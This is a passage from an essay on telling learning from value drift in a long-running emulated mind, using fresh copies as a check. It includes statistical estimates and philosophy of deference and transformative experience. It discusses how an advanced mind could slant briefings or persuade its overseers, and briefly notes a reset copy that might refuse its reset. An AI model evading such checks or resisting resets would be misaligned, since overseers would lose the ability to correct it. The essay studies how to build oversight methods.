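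Suppose every copy has the same small chance, *e*, of giving the opposite of her settled answer to any question. Two fresh copies have the same settled answers, so they disagree only when exactly one of them slips. The chance of this is *d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*). Since *d* is 0.10, each copy slips about 5.3% of the time.

Now let *c* be the share of settled answers that differ between the veteran and the fresh copy. On the questions where nothing has changed, the two disagree with probability *d*, as before. On the questions where the settled answer has changed, they disagree unless exactly one of them slips, so the probability is 1 − *d*. The total share of disagreements, *D*, is therefore:

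*D* = (1 − *c*)*d* + *c*(1 − *d*) = *d* + (1 − 2*d*)*c*

With Ana's numbers, this becomes 0.30 = 0.10 + 0.80*c*, so *c* = 0.25. The veteran has changed about 50 of the 200 answers. Some or all of those changes may be due to things she has learned.

| Settled answer | Questions | Chance of disagreement | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Changed | 50 | 90% | 45 |
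| Total | 200 | 30% | 60 |

The number of changed answers is 50, which is 10 more than you get by subtracting 20 from 60. Only 150 answers are unchanged, so ordinary inconsistency produces 15 disagreements among them, not 20. The other 45 disagreements come from changed answers, and 5 more are missed because one of the copies slips and they agree by accident.

The formula assumes that slips are independent and that the veteran slips as often as a fresh copy. After 1,000 years of thought, she may be more decided and slip less often. If she never slipped, the same results would mean that about 55 answers had changed. The operator can measure her inconsistency by saving her present state, starting two copies from it and comparing their answers.

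The formula also assumes that ordinary inconsistency is the same for every question, and the kidney studies suggest that it isn't. Suppose Ana has no settled view on 40 of the questions and answers them at random, but never wavers on the other 160. Two fresh copies would disagree on about 20 of those 40, and so would the veteran and a fresh copy, even if the veteran has since made up her mind about them. The remaining 40 disagreements between the veteran and the fresh copy would all be real changes, so subtraction gives the right answer in this case.

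The error can also go the other way. Suppose two fresh copies disagree a quarter of the time on 80 questions and never on the other 120, so they again have 20 disagreements. If the veteran has changed her settled answers on only those 80, she will disagree with a fresh copy on three-quarters of them, or 60. The same two results could therefore come from 40, 50 or 80 changed answers. To narrow this down, the operator can question more fresh copies, perhaps ten or twenty, and estimate the inconsistency of each question separately.

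Even if all the assumptions hold, chance affects both counts. If the 200 questions are a random sample of those the operator could have asked, and the fresh copy compared with the veteran was not one of the two used for the baseline, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points for the 30% and 2.1 for the 10%. Together they give *c* a standard error of 4.3 points, or about 8.5 questions, and a 95% range of roughly 33 to 67 changed answers. If the operator only wants to know how many of these 200 answers have changed, the range narrows to about 38 to 62. Halving the 4.3-point standard error would take about 800 questions.

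The estimate does not show which answers have changed. About 15 of the 60 disagreements are probably ordinary inconsistency, and about 5 changed answers are among the 140 agreements. To find the changed answers, the operator could put every question to five fresh copies and to five copies of the veteran's present state, and take the majority answer from each group. With a slip rate of 5.3%, a majority of five would get a settled answer wrong about once in 700 questions. Where the five fresh copies split three to two, the operator should probably leave the question out, because Ana may never have had a settled answer to it.

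## Telling learning from drift when the answers differ

The operator can find out which 50 of Ana's settled answers have changed, but not yet why. The veteran knows a great deal that the fresh copy doesn't, so it may have good reasons to disagree, but it may also have acquired prejudices over a thousand years. The disagreement looks the same in both cases, so the operator has to look for the cause of each change and ask whether Ana at 40 would have accepted it as a good reason.

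### Where a different answer can come from

The table gives one of Ana's answers for each of six possible causes. The questions and answers are invented.

| What changed | Question | Fresh copy | Veteran | What lies behind the veteran's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is it wrong to use up a resource that nobody can replace, if doing so would end hunger for everyone now alive? | Yes | No | She has learned that hunger in one generation also shortens the lives of the next three |
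| Skill | Is it acceptable to bury waste that stays dangerous for 5,000 years, if the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000 each year? | Yes | No | She works out that a leak at some point is more than 99% likely |
| A new argument | Can a policy wrong people who would never have been born without it? | Yes | No | She has met the argument that such people are no worse off, since otherwise they would not exist |
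| Lived experience | May one generation bind later ones with a promise? | Yes | No | She has spent 300 years keeping a promise she made in year 50 |
| Weighting of values | Should a city close a hospital to pay for a flood wall it will need in 200 years? | No | Yes | She cares more about future residents, relative to present patients, than she used to |
| Meaning of a word | Would it be bad if there were no people left in 500 years? | Yes | No | She now uses "people" only for biological humans, and expects emulations to live on |

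A change that comes from facts or skill is usually learning, and outsiders can check the facts and redo the calculations. A change in what a word means to the emulation may not be a change in its values. If the operator replaces "people" in the question with "biological humans or emulations", the long-running emulation and the fresh copy may agree.

But new meanings can be harmful. *AGI and Lock-in* treats them as an especially difficult source of drift, because a mind states most of its goals in terms of other concepts, and it is unclear what happens to those goals when the concepts shift. Suppose the veteran comes to use "person" only for someone who can plan a century ahead. She could still say that every person matters equally while caring about far fewer individuals than before.

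Arguments, experience and weighting are harder to judge. An argument can be clever without being sound. Keeping a promise for three hundred years might teach the veteran how much people give up to keep one, or might just leave her bitter. Her new weighting could come from something she learned, or from spending six centuries among companions who build flood walls.

### Putting the facts into the question

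The simplest test is a conditional question that states the veteran's factual premises, so that both copies answer on the same assumptions. When asking whether it is wrong to use up the resource, the operator adds, "Suppose that hunger in one generation shortens the lives of the next three." If the fresh copy now answers as the veteran does, the missing fact probably explains the earlier difference.

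The philosopher Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes the same reasoning for beliefs. His example is a man who trusts his local weather forecaster but has secretly been seeding the clouds. The forecaster doesn't know this and puts the chance of rain at 5%. The man should not adopt the 5%, but he can still use her judgement by asking what she would think if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a "guru". An "expert", by contrast, is someone whose opinion one adopts as it stands. If *P* is the listener's probability, *P*′ the adviser's, and *X* the extra information that only the listener has, then treating the adviser as a guru about a claim *H* means:

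*P*(*H*, given that the adviser has *P*′) = *P*′(*H*, given *X*)

Ana's operator wants to know what the fresh copy would think if it knew what the veteran has found out. This is useful even if nobody accepts the fresh copy's opinion as correct.

The operator can also ask the veteran the reverse question: "If hunger harmed only the people who suffered it, would it be wrong to use up the resource?" Together, the questions give four answers.

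| Fresh copy, without the fact | Fresh copy, with the fact | Veteran, without the fact | Veteran, with the fact | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | The fact accounts for the change |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Something other than the fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | The two disagree about how much the fact matters |

The reverse question doesn't require telling the fresh copy anything, but the veteran may be unable to set aside a fact she has relied on for centuries, because so many of her other opinions depend on it.

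The same method works for some differences in skill. The operator can do the calculation for the fresh copy and tell her that a leak is more than 99% likely.

A premise can also contain a value judgement. "Suppose that people in 500 years will have no real need of the resource" sounds factual, but the fresh copy and the veteran may disagree about what counts as a real need. A sensible rule is to include a premise only if people with opposite values could agree on how to check whether it is true. The operator should then check it, because a veteran who changed her mind because of a false statistic has not learned anything. When an answer depends on far more facts than a question can hold, the operator should provide a proper briefing.

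### Asking the veteran to explain the difference

Before the veteran sees any of the fresh copy's answers, the operator can ask her to predict each one and explain any difference she expects. Only her predictions on the 50 changed answers are informative. If she predicted that the fresh copy would always agree with her, she would be right on the other 150 questions, a score of 75%, without having noticed any change.

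Suppose the veteran predicts that the fresh copy will call it wrong to use up the resource, and explains that the fresh copy doesn't know about the harm to later generations. The operator then adds this fact to the question. If the fresh copy changes her answer, the veteran's explanation has passed a test it could have failed. If she doesn't, the veteran may be hiding her real reason or may have misidentified it. The real reason could still be a good one that the veteran has forgotten.

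If the veteran mispredicts the fresh copy's answer or misremembers her old views, the operator knows where to look first. But she could predict the answer perfectly and still have drifted, and if she is honest she might explain that two centuries of ridicule wore her down. A dishonest veteran could choose the explanation most likely to persuade her younger self, whose weaknesses she knows better than anyone. The operator should therefore check the veteran's explanation independently and have someone other than her word the question.

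### Three signs of drift

*AGI and Lock-in* lists three reasons to suspect that a mind has drifted after learning something new, and suggests how to check for each. Finnveden and colleagues warn that such methods can also suppress changes from reflection and learning, which they hope many people would want. Ana's operator may therefore need stronger evidence than their institution would before raising an alarm.

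**Open contradiction.** The original version may have stated a value so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the long-running emulation's wishes contradict it. If the fresh copy says that nobody may ever starve people on purpose, and the long-running emulation recommends starving a city to speed up a useful project, the operator hardly needs statistical analysis to recognise the contradiction.

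Few values are that clear, however. Someone who says "never break a promise" probably doesn't mean to forbid breaking a lunch appointment to save a drowning child. Even a real contradiction shows only that the person has changed. Someone might say plainly that animal pain doesn't matter, then change her mind after learning more about animals. This is drift only if her earlier self would have rejected the reasons. A person can also drift a long way without contradicting her old statements if the meanings of her words have changed.

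If the long-running emulation has drifted, a short, faithful summary of its wishes or reasoning may be enough to convince a fresh copy that the emulation has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes having limited AI systems search for such summaries, or letting less-informed versions question the more-informed one about parts of its reasoning. The fresh copy could then recognise that something has gone badly wrong without following a thousand years of thought.

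Almost any long piece of reasoning has an accurate summary that sounds terrible. "She thinks we should let some patients die" fairly describes anyone who accepts that a hospital has to choose whom to treat first. If each accurate summary of a good view has a 5% chance of shocking the fresh copy, independently of the others, a search through 50 summaries will find at least one that shocks her 92% of the time. The operator can measure how often this happens by running the same search on the fresh copy's own opinions, without telling her whose they are. If she condemns her own views nearly as often as the veteran's, her condemnation is weak evidence of drift.

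A summary can also hide drift. A veteran who has become indifferent to strangers may have reached conclusions about them that each sound reasonable on their own, and a fresh copy given an honest summary of each might not be troubled by any of them.

The judgement may depend on the order in which someone hears the arguments, or on something else about the process that shouldn't matter by that person's own standards. For high-stakes decisions, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting many copies of the original mind and giving each a summary that presents the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could also advise on what further copies should hear, and then compare their conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to remove much of the arbitrariness, but perhaps not all.

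For example, the operator could give 20 fresh copies the argument that a policy cannot wrong people who would not otherwise exist. Ten hear the argument before the main objection to it, and ten hear the objection first. If nine copies in one group and eight in the other accept the argument, order probably matters little. If the numbers are nine and two, the veteran's own conclusion may depend on which side she happened to read first. The operator can't repeat her life in a different order to find out, because that would take another thousand subjective years.

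The experiments on trained philosophers showed that some dependence on order is normal, so the operator should compare any such dependence with the effect of order on arguments nobody considers suspect. Order can matter even when someone follows a seemingly reasonable rule. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) argues that in Elga's framework for disagreement, it matters whether one takes account of another person's opinion before or after other evidence.

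The problem is easy to see with a simpler rule than Elga's. Suppose two people are 20% and 80% confident of a claim, and they settle disagreements by averaging. If they average first, they get 50%, and then learning something four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises them to 80%. If they learn it before averaging, their separate opinions rise to 50% and about 94%, which average to 72%. The order changes the result even though neither person has suffered any corruption.

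All 20 copies may agree whatever order of presentation the operator uses and still be reasoning badly. If Ana has always had a weakness for elegant theories, they may all accept an elegant but mistaken one.

### What it means if the fresh copy keeps her old answer

After these tests, some of the 50 changes will still be unexplained, and others will have doubtful explanations. The operator can brief a fresh copy on the veteran's facts and arguments and see whether she adopts the veteran's answer. Learning should be easier to pass on than drift, because it comes with reasons that Ana at 40 would accept. A fresh copy might still reject a true answer because the briefing left out too much, or accept a false one because the briefing was persuasive.

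Suppose, then, that 30% of the changed answers are due to drift and the other 70% to learning. A briefed fresh copy keeps her old answer in 80% of the drift cases and 30% of the learning cases. Nobody has measured any of these rates. They would give the following average results for Ana's 50 changed answers:

| Cause of the change | Fresh copy moves to the veteran's answer | Fresh copy keeps her old answer | Total |
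|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 24.5 | 10.5 | 35 |
| Drift | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 27.5 | 22.5 | 50 |

The probability of drift is 53% (12 out of 22.5) if the fresh copy keeps her old answer and 11% (3 out of 27.5) if she changes it. In an actual test, she might change her answer on 28 questions and keep it on 22. The operator would then expect about 3 cases of drift among the changed answers and about 12 among the others.

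The fresh copy's refusal to change its answer thus raises the probability of drift from 30% to only slightly more than half. For nearly half of the answers on which the fresh copy refuses, the veteran would have learned something. How to treat those 22 answers is a separate decision.

The probabilities also depend heavily on the assumed rates:

| Share of changes due to drift | Keeps old answer if drift | Keeps old answer if learning | Probability of drift if she keeps it | Probability of drift if she moves |
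|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 30% | 53% | 11% |
| 10% | 80% | 30% | 23% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 30% | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 42% | 23% |

The fourth row shows what might happen if the veteran's learning were hard to convey, and the fifth shows what might happen if the briefing were too persuasive. If the fresh copy kept her old answer equally often in both kinds of case, her response would provide no evidence.

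The operator can't recover these rates from the result. Suppose only 5 of the 50 changes are drift, and the fresh copy keeps her old answer in 80% of drift cases and 40% of learning cases. She then keeps it on 4 + 18 = 22 questions. If 30 of the changes are drift and the rates are 60% and 20%, she keeps it on 18 + 4 = 22. So the 22 questions could include 4 cases of drift or 18.

The operator could estimate how often a fresh copy resists learning by looking at changes that outsiders can verify, such as Ana's answer about the buried waste. But sums and facts are probably much easier to convey than moral insight. Estimating how often the copy resists drift would require known cases of drift, and the only sure way to get those is to corrupt somebody deliberately. The 50 answers are also not independent, because a single change in how Ana weighs the future against the present might account for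 a dozen of them.

### How far to trust a later self

Assuming that 30% of the changes are drift means judging, before examining the veteran's answers, how far to trust her. Philosophers have discussed a similar question about how much people should defer to their own future opinions.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle called Reflection. If *p*ₜ is the probability a person will assign at some later time *t*, then in its simplest form the principle requires:

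*P*(*A*, given that *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

So if a woman learned that next year she would be 90% sure of something, she should be 90% sure of it now. Van Fraassen argues for this with the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m. Given the methods he uses, he is certain to lower that to less than 20% by 8 a.m., whatever data arrive overnight. Something must be wrong with how he forms his opinions, because his evening forecast conflicts with every forecast he could make in the morning.

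A similar argument applies to values. A boy regards one block as worth three marbles, but knows that in a year he will regard one marble as worth three blocks. If he trades at both rates, he can sell three marbles for one block now and buy them back for nine blocks later. He ends up with the marbles he started with and eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen no longer wanted to base the principle on such bets and trades, but thought they were useful illustrations.

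A fresh copy who followed Reflection without exception would adopt the veteran's opinion as soon as she heard it. She would then be useless as a check, because the two would agree regardless of whether the veteran had become wise or gone mad.

Ulysses seems to be an obvious exception to Reflection. He expects that when he hears the sirens he will want to steer towards the rocks, and he is right not to want it beforehand. Van Fraassen replies that Reflection covers only opinions that a person will genuinely hold as their own, which excludes those of someone under hypnosis or unable to form a considered opinion. For everyone else, he appeals to integrity. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that she will have this deficiency for the next five years. She should resolve to change her mind only for good reasons, and treat any new sympathy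 for materialism with suspicion, rather than simply predict that she will become a materialist.

Ana could have made such a resolution before her scan, and it might have helped. But the operator still has to find out whether the veteran kept it for a thousand years, and can't rely on her word that her opinions are her own.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that a person should follow Reflection fully only if she is certain that she will receive true evidence and update on it as her present probabilities prescribe. If she expects to fall short, she should correct for the expected error. Her probability for a claim, given that her later self will have confidence *r* in it, should be *r* − *D*, where *D* is the amount by which she expects *r* to exceed what the evidence supports.

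In one of Briggs's examples, a magician named Persi can convince anyone that he knows how a coin has landed. His listener thinks there is a 90% chance that he really does know. If Persi reports heads, she will become certain of heads. But he will be right 90% of the time because he knows and another 5% because he guesses correctly, so her current probability of heads, given that she will become certain of it, should be only 95%. Here *D* is 5 percentage points.

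The formula follows from the rules of probability, but the size of *D* has to be determined some other way. An operator who thought the veteran was overconfident by 20 points could correct for that, but would first need a reason to choose 20 rather than 2 or 60.

Another of Briggs's examples is closer to Ana's situation. An agnostic is considering a PhD at the fictional William James University, where the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs. She expects that studying there would make her believe in God. According to Briggs, she shouldn't defer to her later self if the university would ruin her standards of reasoning, should defer if it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she used to miss, and should defer only in part if it would do some of both. The veteran Ana has in effect spent a thousand years at such a university, and the fresh copy can't tell from the outside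 which of the three happened. Briggs's account also leaves out an education that gives someone good reason to question the updating rule itself, as a thousand years of philosophy might well do.

Elga's work on disagreement suggests how to choose the starting figure. When two people disagree, each should use the probability she would have given to being right before working through the disputed question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. For example, if a woman already believed that her friend was 80% likely to be wrong when they disagreed in hot weather, she should be 80% confident that her friend is wrong when such a disagreement arises.

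Ana's operator could similarly estimate the chance of drift from the records of the veteran's life before looking at the answers. An opinion that changed during a decade of isolation would start with a higher probability of drift than one that changed during a well-run debate. The estimates would be rough, but the operator could not adjust them to favour an answer.

Elga also argues against using the disagreements themselves as evidence of who is the better judge. In his example, two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever learning which horses won. If one of them assumed that she was 70% likely to be right each time they disagreed, she would eventually become almost certain that she was the better judge. Likewise, 50 disagreements between the veteran and the fresh copy aren't by themselves evidence that the copy is naive or that the veteran has been corrupted.

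The operator can test the veteran and the fresh copy on arithmetic problems with known answers, but can rarely do this for moral questions. In another of Elga's examples, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment, so Ann has no agreed answers to related questions by which to judge Beth's reliability. She can think Beth clever and well informed and still expect her to be wrong. The veteran and the fresh copy are probably in the same position, because the veteran has spent a thousand years connecting her opinions about future people to everything else she believes.

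### Recognising a good argument

All of these methods assume that someone can tell a good argument from one that merely changes people's minds. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, describes philosophy as what people do when they try to answer questions for which they have no other established method. What we owe to future people is a philosophical question, and a philosopher usually can't run an experiment, as a scientist can, to see whether a plausible argument has led her astray.

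Dai has argued that we can't be confident that a mind will handle philosophical arguments correctly unless we deeply understand what correct philosophical reasoning is, the study of which Dai calls "metaphilosophy". Using many copies of a person doesn't remove the difficulty, because they may all tend to make the same mistake. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that defending people against manipulation by AI systems may require solving metaphilosophy, and that this may take at least several decades. Dai is writing about AI systems, but the concern also applies to the veteran, who has had a thousand years to practise arguing and knows exactly whom she has to convince.

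If Dai is right, the operator's calculation is incomplete. A fresh copy who moves to the veteran's answer may have been persuaded by a good argument or a bad one, and she would feel convinced either way.

The check can be useful without a complete theory of good reasoning. People recognised invalid arguments long before anyone wrote down the rules of logic, and an operator can often find a false premise, a word used in two senses or a conclusion that depends on the order of presentation. The definition of drift also refers to what the starting person would accept as a good reason, which is easier to investigate than whether a reason is actually good. If Ana at 40 would reject the veteran's reasoning after understanding it, the operator has learned something important, even if nobody can say which of them is right.

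Waiting for a theory would not avoid the problem either, because somebody would have to judge the arguments for the theory. Dai acknowledges that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. Dai could think of only two forms the solution might take, instructions that people could safely follow or algorithms for reasoning in a formal language, and was not very optimistic about either.

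I think this reply justifies using the check to find changes Ana would reject, but not treating her acceptance as proof that a change is sound. If the veteran's argument exploits a weakness Ana already had at 40, the fresh copy will probably accept it too, and the operator will count corruption as learning.

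## What a briefing can and cannot pass on

A fresh copy may keep Ana's old answer only because her briefing left out whatever changed the veteran's mind. This is more likely if the veteran changed her mind through experience than if she learned a new fact. She can state a fact in one sentence, but she may be unable to write down what three centuries of keeping a promise taught her.

### Facts, arguments and skill

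Facts are the easiest things to pass on, because stating a fact usually takes far less time than discovering it. Suppose the veteran spent 40 years establishing that hunger in one generation shortens the lives of the next three. The fresh copy can read this in ten seconds. If outsiders have checked it, she doesn't need to know how the veteran discovered it.

Arguments take longer, because the fresh copy has to follow an argument to judge it. Following an argument is still much quicker than inventing one, at least when it is short. If she has a 99% chance of understanding each step, she has a 90% chance of understanding all of a 10-step argument but only a 13% chance with 200 steps. Her actual chances are higher because she can reread and ask questions, but she will probably have to take some steps of a long argument on trust.

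*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) offers a standard for such cases in its discussion of when a better-informed version of a person may advise the actual one. The actual person need not understand the justification for the advice, but someone she has good reason to trust must be able to see it. For the fresh copy, that trusted party might be an outside mathematician, another copy with more training, or an earlier saved state of the veteran.

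Skill is harder to pass on. Giving the fresh copy the answer to the sum about the buried waste doesn't make her better at sums. Suppose the veteran has compared 3,000 old forecasts with what actually happened, and can now sense when a forecast rests on too little evidence. If she can't explain how she does this as a set of rules, the fresh copy has to practise on the same forecasts, which takes 150 days at 20 a day. The outcomes are known, so the operator can check whether the training worked.

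*What Imagination Teaches* (Kind, 2018) explains the philosopher David Lewis's view that knowing what an experience is like is a kind of skill. On this view, a person who sees red for the first time gains the abilities to imagine, recognise and remember it, but learns no new fact. Short of neurosurgery or magic, she can get these abilities only by seeing red.

Because software can be edited, Ana's operator could try something close to neurosurgery and copy the relevant connections from the veteran into the fresh copy. But nobody knows how to find those connections, and copying them might transfer the veteran's values along with her skill, which would make the fresh copy useless as a baseline.

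### Being told about a life and having lived it

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty in defining what is good for a person. Her actual desires are a poor guide, since she may want to drink a glass of bleach that she thinks is water. Full-information accounts therefore define her good as what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. Loeb writes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) that these accounts appeal partly because they make a person's good depend on something in her.

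A fully informed person would have different needs. She would never want to look up when a film starts, because she would already know. So the philosopher Peter Railton's version goes by what she would want her uninformed self to want. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this imagined person an "Ideal Advisor".

These accounts are about what is good for one person, whereas Ana's question is about what people owe others. But a fully briefed fresh copy would be much like an Ideal Advisor, since she would be Ana at 40 with the veteran's knowledge added. If nobody could hold all that knowledge and still judge as Ana, no briefing could produce such a copy.

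Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* examines whether this argument also defeats a related proposal for choosing an AI's goals. It traces the argument to two claims: that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make her unable to experience another without bias. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls the example of a first kiss. Someone who wanted to know what every possible first kiss would be like could not try them one after another, because only the first would be a first kiss.

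One way around this is to give the adviser amnesia, so that she lives each life without remembering the others and gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that this would work. Suddenly remembering a life alongside a thousand others may be very different from living it, so the adviser might misjudge what living it was like. The process might also drive her mad. Stipulating that she stays sane wouldn't help, because a mind that could bear all this might be too unlike the original person's to speak for her.

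Sobel also worried that an adviser who had known much better lives might judge her ordinary self better off dead, only because of the contrast. Similarly, a veteran Ana who is used to living for centuries might come to think that a life of 80 years is hardly worth starting, and care less whether future people get one. If the operator gave a fresh copy the same experience of long life, she might come to agree without having learned anything about 80-year lives. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel argues that the limits a full-information account removes help to shape how people value things.

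Rosati reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, notes that a person who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing what sort of person to become. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is different, because someone can eat either without having different tastes. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

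Rosati's second objection is that even if such an adviser could exist, the actual person may not care what the adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would like her to.

### Living the lives in separate copies

Half of the amnesia device is easy for an emulation. The operator can start several fresh copies and give each a different life, and none will remember the others' lives because it hasn't lived them. The hard part is the end, when one person is supposed to receive all the memories, because copying software doesn't provide a way to merge what two minds have learned.

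*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests leaving out the merger. Many versions of a person, developed along different paths, would form a parliament that votes and makes trades. Nobody would have to recover from amnesia, so two of Sobel's objections would no longer apply. But no member would have lived all the lives, so each may overrate or underrate the ones she knows only from the others' reports. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a parliament picked at random would also be mostly mad.

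Defenders of full-information accounts have other replies. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that an all-knowing adviser is very hard to imagine, and suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs Sobel's argument and surveys responses to it, reports Beaulieu's thesis that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate conflicting points of view, and Tupa's doubt that knowing what something is like matters much to evaluating it. If Tupa is right, a fresh copy could judge a life well from an accurate description.

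Rosati also worries that people may have ideals that conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting those ideals among a person's motives. This matters for Ana, who at 40 may have been impatient with strangers and wished she weren't. A veteran who has become patient differs from the fresh copy in a way that both of them want.

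For an operator, the most useful reply is that a method can make mistakes and still be worth using. *Against utilitarianism* argues that Sobel's conclusion depends on requiring an adviser who never errs, and that almost no way of making moral judgements could meet that requirement. Someone who has to define a person's good may need a perfect adviser, but Ana's operator only needs the fresh copy's answers to be better evidence than a guess. In 2009, Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available, though he granted that serious objections remained.

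### Experiences that no description conveys

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) takes the first of Sobel's two claims further by imagining a person with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it. They say that life has a meaning it never had before, that they would never go back, and that they can't explain why to a human. She can't compare the two lives, because she has no idea what it is like to be a vampire. Her friends' enthusiasm is weak evidence, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

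The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two kinds of change. An epistemic transformation teaches someone what an experience is like, which she could learn only by having it. A personal transformation changes her core preferences, her goals or the way she approaches life. Tasting an unfamiliar food is usually only epistemic, while having a child, Paul's main real-life example, is often both.

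The veteran is like the vampire friends. Asked whether one generation may bind later ones with a promise, she may tell the fresh copy, "You would have to keep one for 300 years to understand." That may be true, but she would also say it if the 300 years had merely made her bitter, and she might sincerely believe it in either case.

Critics doubt that so much can be known only through experience. The encyclopedia describes Harman's argument that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Sharadin's version starts from parents' circumstances, such as being short of sleep and money, which many people who aren't parents have also experienced. Kind calls the general method "imaginative scaffolding", in which a person imagines a new experience by adding to, taking away from and modifying ones she has had. Kind also asks whether climbing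 Everest is a new kind of experience for a climber who has already used ice axes and oxygen masks on other high mountains. Climbers do say that it changed their lives, but many experiences may do that even when all their parts are familiar.

By the age of 40, Ana had presumably kept some promises for years and come to resent a few of them. She could draw on that to imagine keeping one for 300 years, though she might misjudge the effect of so much time. Paul replies to Harman that a person with enough similar experience has already been through the transformation, so the later experience is no longer transformative for her. What a description cannot convey therefore varies from person to person, and the operator has to find out what Ana can imagine.

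Suppose the veteran kept a diary during the 300 years. The operator could let a fresh copy read 100 entries and then, for each of 50 others, ask her to choose between the veteran's recorded reaction and a plausible alternative. She can predict a reaction without approving of it. She would get about 25 right by guessing. If she gets 45, she can probably imagine that life quite well, and her refusal to accept the veteran's conclusion deserves more weight.

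If she does no better than chance, her refusal is much weaker evidence of drift. Suppose, as before, that 30% of changes are due to drift and that a briefed copy keeps her old answer in 80% of those cases. If she would also keep it in 75% of the cases where the veteran learned something from experience, her refusal raises the probability of drift from 30% to only 31%.

The operator could also have a fresh copy keep a promise for decades and see what she concludes, but she may learn something different from what the veteran learned. Randell (2023) argues in *Familiar transformative experiences* that what an experience teaches can depend on a person's perspective and social surroundings. The veteran had already been thinking for 50 years when she made her promise, and particular friends relied on it.

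### A thousand years in one year

Time also limits what a briefing can pass on. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb objected to full-information accounts partly because learning enough would take lifetimes. A one-year briefing on 1,000 years of thought allows about 86 seconds for each day of the veteran's life. A veteran who wrote 1,000 words a day would leave 365 million words. A fresh copy who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 44 million of them in the year, or 12%, without stopping to think about them.

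The problem is smaller than this suggests, because much of what the veteran wrote will be repetition, early drafts and ideas she gave up, and a student can learn in a year mathematics that took generations to work out. But some of her judgement probably comes from the ideas she gave up. Reading in a summary that one approach fails doesn't teach the fresh copy to recognise the next approach that will fail in the same way.

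The problem also grows as the run gets longer, because each new copy has more notes to catch up on than the last. The same is true of the scientist who is reset every hour. A critic of that scheme pointed out that giving the copies more time would make them more likely to change, and eventually to refuse the reset.

The growing pile of notes is less of a problem for Ana's operator, because the fresh copy only checks the work while the veteran carries on with it. If a briefing takes 0.1% of the run so far, it lasts about five weeks in year 100, a year in year 1,000 and ten years in year 10,000. Up to year 1,000, briefings would total 5.5 subjective years with a check every century, or 50.5 with a check every ten years. Both totals are small compared with the run itself. The more serious risk is that the briefing changes the copy, since a copy who has studied for ten years is no longer Ana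 at 40.

*AGI and Lock-in* replies that a freshly started mind needs to know only what is required to judge the case in front of it. Briefing it on the question about buried waste might take an afternoon. The operator could divide the 50 changed answers among 50 fresh copies and give each a week of briefing on one question. Together they would receive almost a year of briefing, but none would have lived for more than about a week since the scan.

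This works best when the questions are separate, but many of Ana's are connected. The veteran's answer about closing a hospital to pay for a flood wall may depend on her view of what makes a life go well, which may depend on a dozen other conclusions. Somebody also has to decide what is relevant, and if the veteran does, she could slant the briefing, even without meaning to.

### Increasing the briefing step by step

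A fresh copy with no briefing answers without knowing what has happened since the scan. A copy who received everything, including the experiences, would have to live through the same thousand years. She would then be another veteran, and would agree with the first one whether the two had grown wise or drifted in the same way. No briefing length in between is obviously right, but the operator can brief different copies at different lengths.

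Suppose the operator starts five groups of five fresh copies. The first group gets no briefing. The second spends a week learning facts the veteran knows. The third spends a month and also studies her arguments, the fourth spends six months and adds training in her skills, and the fifth spends a year and adds accounts of her experiences. Each copy answers the questions only once. The briefings take about eight subjective years in total across all the copies.

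A year as an emulation might change Ana's answers even without a briefing, so the operator needs comparison copies who spend the same lengths of time on unrelated reading. That doubles the total to 16 years, or 1.6% of the veteran's run.

The table shows five possible results, all with invented numbers. Each number is the number of changed questions, out of 50, on which most copies in the group give the veteran's answer.

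| Pattern | No briefing | 1 week: facts | 1 month: arguments added | 6 months: training added | 1 year: experiences added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise, then level | 0 | 20 | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| Steady rise | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Late jump | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 28 |
| Almost flat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rise and fall | 0 | 15 | 26 | 18 | 9 |

The first three patterns all end at 28, so an operator who gave only the one-year briefing would have seen the same result in each case, with 22 answers unexplained.

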